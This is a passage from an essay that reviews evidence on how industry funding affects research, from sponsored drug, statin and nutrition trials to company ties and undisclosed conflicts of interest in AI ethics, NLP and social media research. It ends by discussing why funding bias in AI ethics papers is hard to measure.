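Medical researchers have made such comparisons since the mid-1990s. In computing, people have mostly counted ties between researchers and companies. These counts can show that ties are common, and sometimes that researchers fail to disclose them, but not that the ties changed anyone's conclusions. Critics sometimes write as if the counts showed this.

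### Drug trials sorted by sponsor

Drug trials are unusually easy to compare. Most reports declare who paid, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out. The largest comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues published in 2017 for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They combined 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials.

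Studies of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely to report that a product worked if its manufacturer had sponsored them (plausible range 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. This tendency is called the funding effect.

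Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They also found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies, so people who read only the conclusions may get a more favorable impression than the results support.

There is much less evidence on side effects. Only four papers compared safety results in sponsored and other trials, and sponsored trials could plausibly have reported favourable results anywhere from a third less often than other trials to almost three times as often. Research on AI ethics is mostly about harms, so this uncertain safety comparison is more relevant to it than the better-measured effects of funding.

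Studies don't always find a link between industry sponsorship and positive results. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgical trials, of which five found a link and six didn't.

### Which company paid for the statin trial?

Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol, and several companies sell competing ones. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) examined 192 trials that compared a statin with another statin or with a different kind of drug. Companies had funded 95 of the trials, and 70 disclosed no funding source.

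Bero and colleagues found no clear difference between company-funded trials and all the others in how often they favoured the drug under test. But among the 95 company-funded trials, the odds of a favourable result were about 20 times higher if the maker of the drug under test had paid, and the odds of a favourable conclusion were about 35 times higher.

Odds ratios are easy to misread. Suppose 20% of trials favoured a drug when another company had paid for them. An odds ratio of 20 means that about 83% would favour it when its own maker had paid. The estimate is very imprecise, and the true figure in this example could be anywhere from 52% to 96%, but even 52% is much higher than 20%.

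The companies could have produced this pattern without falsifying anything. Bero and colleagues cite a review of 42 trials comparing statins, almost all of which used non-equivalent doses. A company can also leave an unfavourable trial unpublished. Hidden sponsorship could explain some of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if nearly all the trials with undisclosed funding had the inconvenient sponsor.

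The lack of a difference in the full sample does not rule out funding bias. When rival companies each pay for studies that favour their own product, their biases can cancel out in a simple comparison of industry-funded studies with all others. If researchers one day compare safety tests of AI models, they'll need to record which developer paid for each test, because a test of Claude funded by a competitor is not independent either.

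### Food and drink

The funding effect appears in food research as well as in medicine. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes a study of 206 publications on the health effects of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the research than when industry had paid nothing.

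Of the 35 studies that tested drinks on people, 16 had only industry funding, and none of those reported an unfavourable outcome. Seven of the other 19 did. If funding made no difference, all seven would fall among those 19 by chance less than 1% of the time.

Food research also offers a rare measurement of topics. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 40% of a set of projects sponsored by the food industry concentrated on lack of exercise as a health risk, and 10% on highly processed food. We would expect this pattern if companies funded research to draw attention away from their products. But to be sure that the sponsors caused it, we would need the same percentages for publicly funded projects, since many scientists study exercise without food industry funding.

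### Who pays computer scientists

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, the best-known count in computing, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry. They looked up the published CVs and websites of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Forty-nine of them had published at least one paper on the ethics of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

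Abdalla and Abdalla could determine the funding of 33 of the 49. Of those 33, 19 (58%) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. The number with ties to such a company rises to 32 (97%) if student fellowships, internships, consulting and past jobs also count.

The 97% figure is probably too high for the whole group. Researchers can show that a professor has a tie by finding one old internship, but they need a fairly complete CV to show that a professor has none. Professors with no ties are therefore more likely to be among the 16 unknowns. Depending on what those 16 had received, the share with direct funding could be from 39% to 71%.

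Among professors working on any kind of AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding had received company money. That is 58%, the same share as among those who wrote about ethics, so this is no evidence that companies were seeking out ethicists in particular. Companies seem to have been funding AI researchers in general, some of whom also wrote about ethics.

Abdalla and Abdalla also found 17 position papers on AI's effects on society in *Nature* and *Science*, of which ten (59%) had an author with a past or present financial tie. With only 17 papers, that percentage is very rough. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) describes the result more broadly, as 59% of papers on ethical and social implications in top AI journals, although *Nature* and *Science* are not AI journals.

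Two later studies cover far more papers but deal less with ethics. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, and found that 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. It was highest at the most prestigious conferences and lowest at workshops.

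Gnewuch and Ruas instead looked for company funding in the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies had funded 0.6% of papers in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. For papers on language, the share was 11% between 2018 and 2022. Bosten and Kleinberg, however, found a company-affiliated author on roughly a third of papers at the two language conferences they included, over a longer period. Much of the gap is probably due to the studies counting different ties, because few authors mention their salary in the acknowledgements. Readers therefore need to know which kind of tie a percentage counts to interpret it as a measure of industry influence.

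Company-funded papers were also cited more. Gnewuch and Ruas classed 12% of them as highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or non-profit funding and 2% of papers with no funding. Companies may have backed researchers who were already doing well, or paid for computing power that made better experiments possible. The data end in 2022, before OpenAI and Anthropic began most of the grant programmes described earlier.

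Bosten and Kleinberg call every company affiliation a conflict of interest, but add that a conflict needn't be a problem. They measured who wrote the papers, not what the papers concluded. Most of the research in both studies is unrelated to ethics or safety.

### A fairness conference and its sponsors

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is a leading venue for research on the harms of algorithms. Abdalla and Abdalla found that Google sponsored it in each of its first three years, and that Microsoft and Facebook sponsored it in two of the three.

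In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argued that companies use the conference to certify their commitment to ethics. Their main example is a 2021 paper that audited software from Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants. Pymetrics gave the university researchers access to its code, paid their team, and had them keep to criteria it supplied. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive.

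Here the company controlled the research question as well as the money and the data. Disclosure wouldn't have fixed that, because the employees' names were already on the paper. But this is only one paper, and Young and colleagues did not compare sponsored and unsponsored work at the conference.

*Four Years of FAccT* (2022) reports on an anonymous survey of people who had written, reviewed or organised for the FAccT conference. Worry about industry influence was a major theme. One respondent wrote that "some questions are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". Only 60 people took part, and those with a complaint may have been more likely to reply.

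However, Google's sponsorship did not give it control over which papers the conference accepted. In 2021 the conference published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that Google had told its employees to withdraw.

The organisers reviewed their rules in response to the criticism, considering a letter of concern and the paper by Young and colleagues (FAccT, 2023). FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* gives sponsors no say over papers, speakers or prizes, and puts all their money into a general fund. A top sponsor pays $75,000 for a large logo, a sign, spoken thanks, up to eight free registrations and access to a list of attendees who agreed to share their details. Two objections from the steering committee force a vote on a proposed sponsor.

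These rules guard well against sponsors choosing the conference programme. They can't do much to stop companies from improving their reputations through sponsorship, since a company pays partly to have its logo seen at an ethics conference, and the policy itself acknowledges that the conference may lend sponsors legitimacy. The rules also don't address a larger source of influence that Young and colleagues mention: technology companies pay the salaries of many of the organisers.

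Papers now have a section for competing interests, but under the FAccT author guide (2026), authors must leave it out when they submit because it could reveal who they are. This keeps reviewers from favouring famous authors, but they also judge the paper without seeing its statement of who paid for it.

### What social media researchers left out

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, the most thorough study of disclosure, covers 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. The researchers searched public records for each author's ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, which could be funding, a job or a publication written with an employee. They counted a tie only if it fell within the journal's disclosure period, which ranges from three to five years.

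They found ties for 49% of the articles. Even a reader who checked the authors' affiliations, the funding statement and the acknowledgements could have learned of a tie from only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

Some of the missing disclosures could reflect honest disagreement about the rules. Past collaboration was the most common kind of tie, and a scientist who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee may not consider that a competing interest in a study of Twitter. But this can't explain everything, because the mix of funding, jobs and collaborations was similar in papers that disclosed a tie and papers that didn't, which means researchers were leaving out grants too.

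Only 21% of authors had any ties, and a tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a tie. A third of the 80 academic editors also had ties, which no published article disclosed. Editors with ties had handled papers by their own recent co-authors in 11% of cases, while the researchers found no such cases among editors without ties.

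The researchers also estimate that about 80% of the articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This figure is much less certain than the 49% because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who let journals publish their names, about 30% of whom had ties. A reviewer with an old grant from Google also has far less influence on a paper than its author does.

All four researchers had already criticised the industry's influence in an earlier paper. They have not released their dataset because it would identify individuals, so outsiders can't check how the team classified each person, though they could in principle rebuild the data from public records. When the team compared those records with editors' CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor, so the true number of ties is probably higher.

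Bak-Coleman and colleagues made a cruder comparison in their earlier paper. Meta's research blog named more than a thousand recipients of the company's open awards or fellowships, but a search of OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's money.

One number counts people and the other counts papers, so the gap between them doesn't show that more than half of these people failed to disclose their funding. More than 2,500 acknowledgements would be missing if each person had written three papers with Meta's money, but none would be missing if five people shared each award and wrote one paper together. A fellowship may also support a student who never publishes, and a database can miss a funding statement. On the other hand, the blog leaves out informal gifts, so Meta has funded more people than it names. Calculating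 a disclosure rate would require tracing each award to the papers it paid for.

Comparable evidence for AI is patchy. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell examined an article by 17 academics who wanted strong evidence of risk before governments adopted far-reaching AI rules. Five had company affiliations that the article didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded technology companies. A note added to the article in October 2024 stated that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name them.

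Casper and colleagues were arguing against that article, so they had a reason to look for omissions, but they're right that a legislator would want to know about them. The rules in AI research also make omissions easy. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the code of ethics of the main association for language research doesn't require a conflict-of-interest statement, and they suggest adding a checkbox to the submission form.

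### Ninety academics on adapting to industry

Researchers can also change their plans long before they write a paper with a disclosure statement. For *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics in six university AI networks in the US, Britain and Australia between May 2022 and March 2023.

Some researchers had adjusted their work to fit what companies wanted. Others resisted by arguing over what counts as AI, or kept their plans but redescribed them to look closer to industry's interests. Several thought the main danger was that companies would lose interest in their work, and worried that hype would raise expectations they couldn't meet. One scholar in the humanities or social sciences said that if they could follow their own interests, "I'd look more like a traditional humanities scholar".

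Much of the pressure came from universities and public funders, which reward research with "impact". In practice, that often means working with a company. Academics on insecure contracts may also need an industry job later. Another interviewee said that public funders had been withdrawing from the humanities, and described colleagues "rebranding themselves" as AI ethics researchers because there was a little money in it. So public money doesn't automatically offset industry's influence, and it adds to that influence when the funder requires a corporate partner.

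These interviews are the best evidence here that money changes what academics choose to study, because some participants said it had changed their own choices. Berman and colleagues don't report how many said this, and they recruited some participants through others, so the interviews can't show how common it is. The interviews also provide no evidence about whether money changed anyone's conclusions.

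The social media articles offer a second, weaker sign that industry influences research topics, since few of those on how platforms work had industry ties. But ties were about as common in research on mental health, which has caused Meta a great deal of trouble, as in the field as a whole. They would probably be rarer there if companies were steering scholars away from every subject dangerous to them. Companies might instead be funding the safer questions within that subject, and the researchers say that differences within each topic still need study.

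Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, found 249 cases of corporate influence in 100 articles published around four AI policy events. Most of the cases concern regulation, so the paper adds little on research. The paper does report that AI companies have retaliated against researchers, but a count of cases in articles about policy events can't show how often that happens.

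### Why nobody can score an ethics paper like a drug trial

The data support the claim that ties are common in AI ethics, at least among professors at four elite universities in 2020. Many of these ties probably go undisclosed, judging by research on social media and the weak disclosure rules in computing. None of these studies measures ties or disclosure among AI safety researchers as a group, though many of those researchers work for AI companies or live on grants. None tests whether company money changes conclusions in AI ethics or AI safety.

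That last test would be hard to do well, because fair-minded readers could disagree about whether an ethics paper favours a company. Statin trials are easier to compare, since they address nearly the same question and it is clear which drug did better. But suppose a researcher with an OpenAI grant writes that future AI systems may escape human control. The paper could hurt OpenAI by encouraging governments to restrict it. It could also help OpenAI by advertising how powerful its products are or by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

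Sample size is also a problem. If half of independent papers favoured the industry and the funding effect were as large as in drug research, a study would need about 210 funded and 210 independent papers to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. AI ethics has produced that many papers in total, but not on any single question.

Part of the method would still work for AI papers. In the statin study, one of the two people who scored the trials did not know who had funded them, and the two agreed closely. Researchers could choose AI papers on a narrow question, such as whether a particular model passes a particular safety test, and have readers score them with the names and acknowledgements removed. They would first have to write down what counts as favourable.

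Even a clear difference could result from selection, because scholars who already like a company's approach are more likely to apply for its money, and the company is more likely to choose them. Success may also come before funding, since famous researchers attract more offers. The social media researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether industry ties lead to prominence or result from it.

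Researchers' training also matters. In the survey for *Studying People to Study AI*, researchers with a technical background tended to value studies of human subjects less than other respondents did. Young and colleagues partly blame conflicts of interest for FAccT's technical approach to ethics, but computer scientists might well have taken that approach without company money.

Self-selection is a good answer to the charge that a grant bought a scholar's opinion, but a much weaker defence of the literature as a whole, because industrial selection can skew what gets published without changing anyone's mind.

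Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to separate the two. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing what academics publish before and after they join a company. Comparing people who narrowly won a grant with people who narrowly missed one would be better still, because the two groups should have started out with similar views and talent. OpenAI's programme on mental health had far more applicants than grants, so many applicants must have narrowly missed one. OpenAI would have to share its rankings, and the applicants would have to agree.
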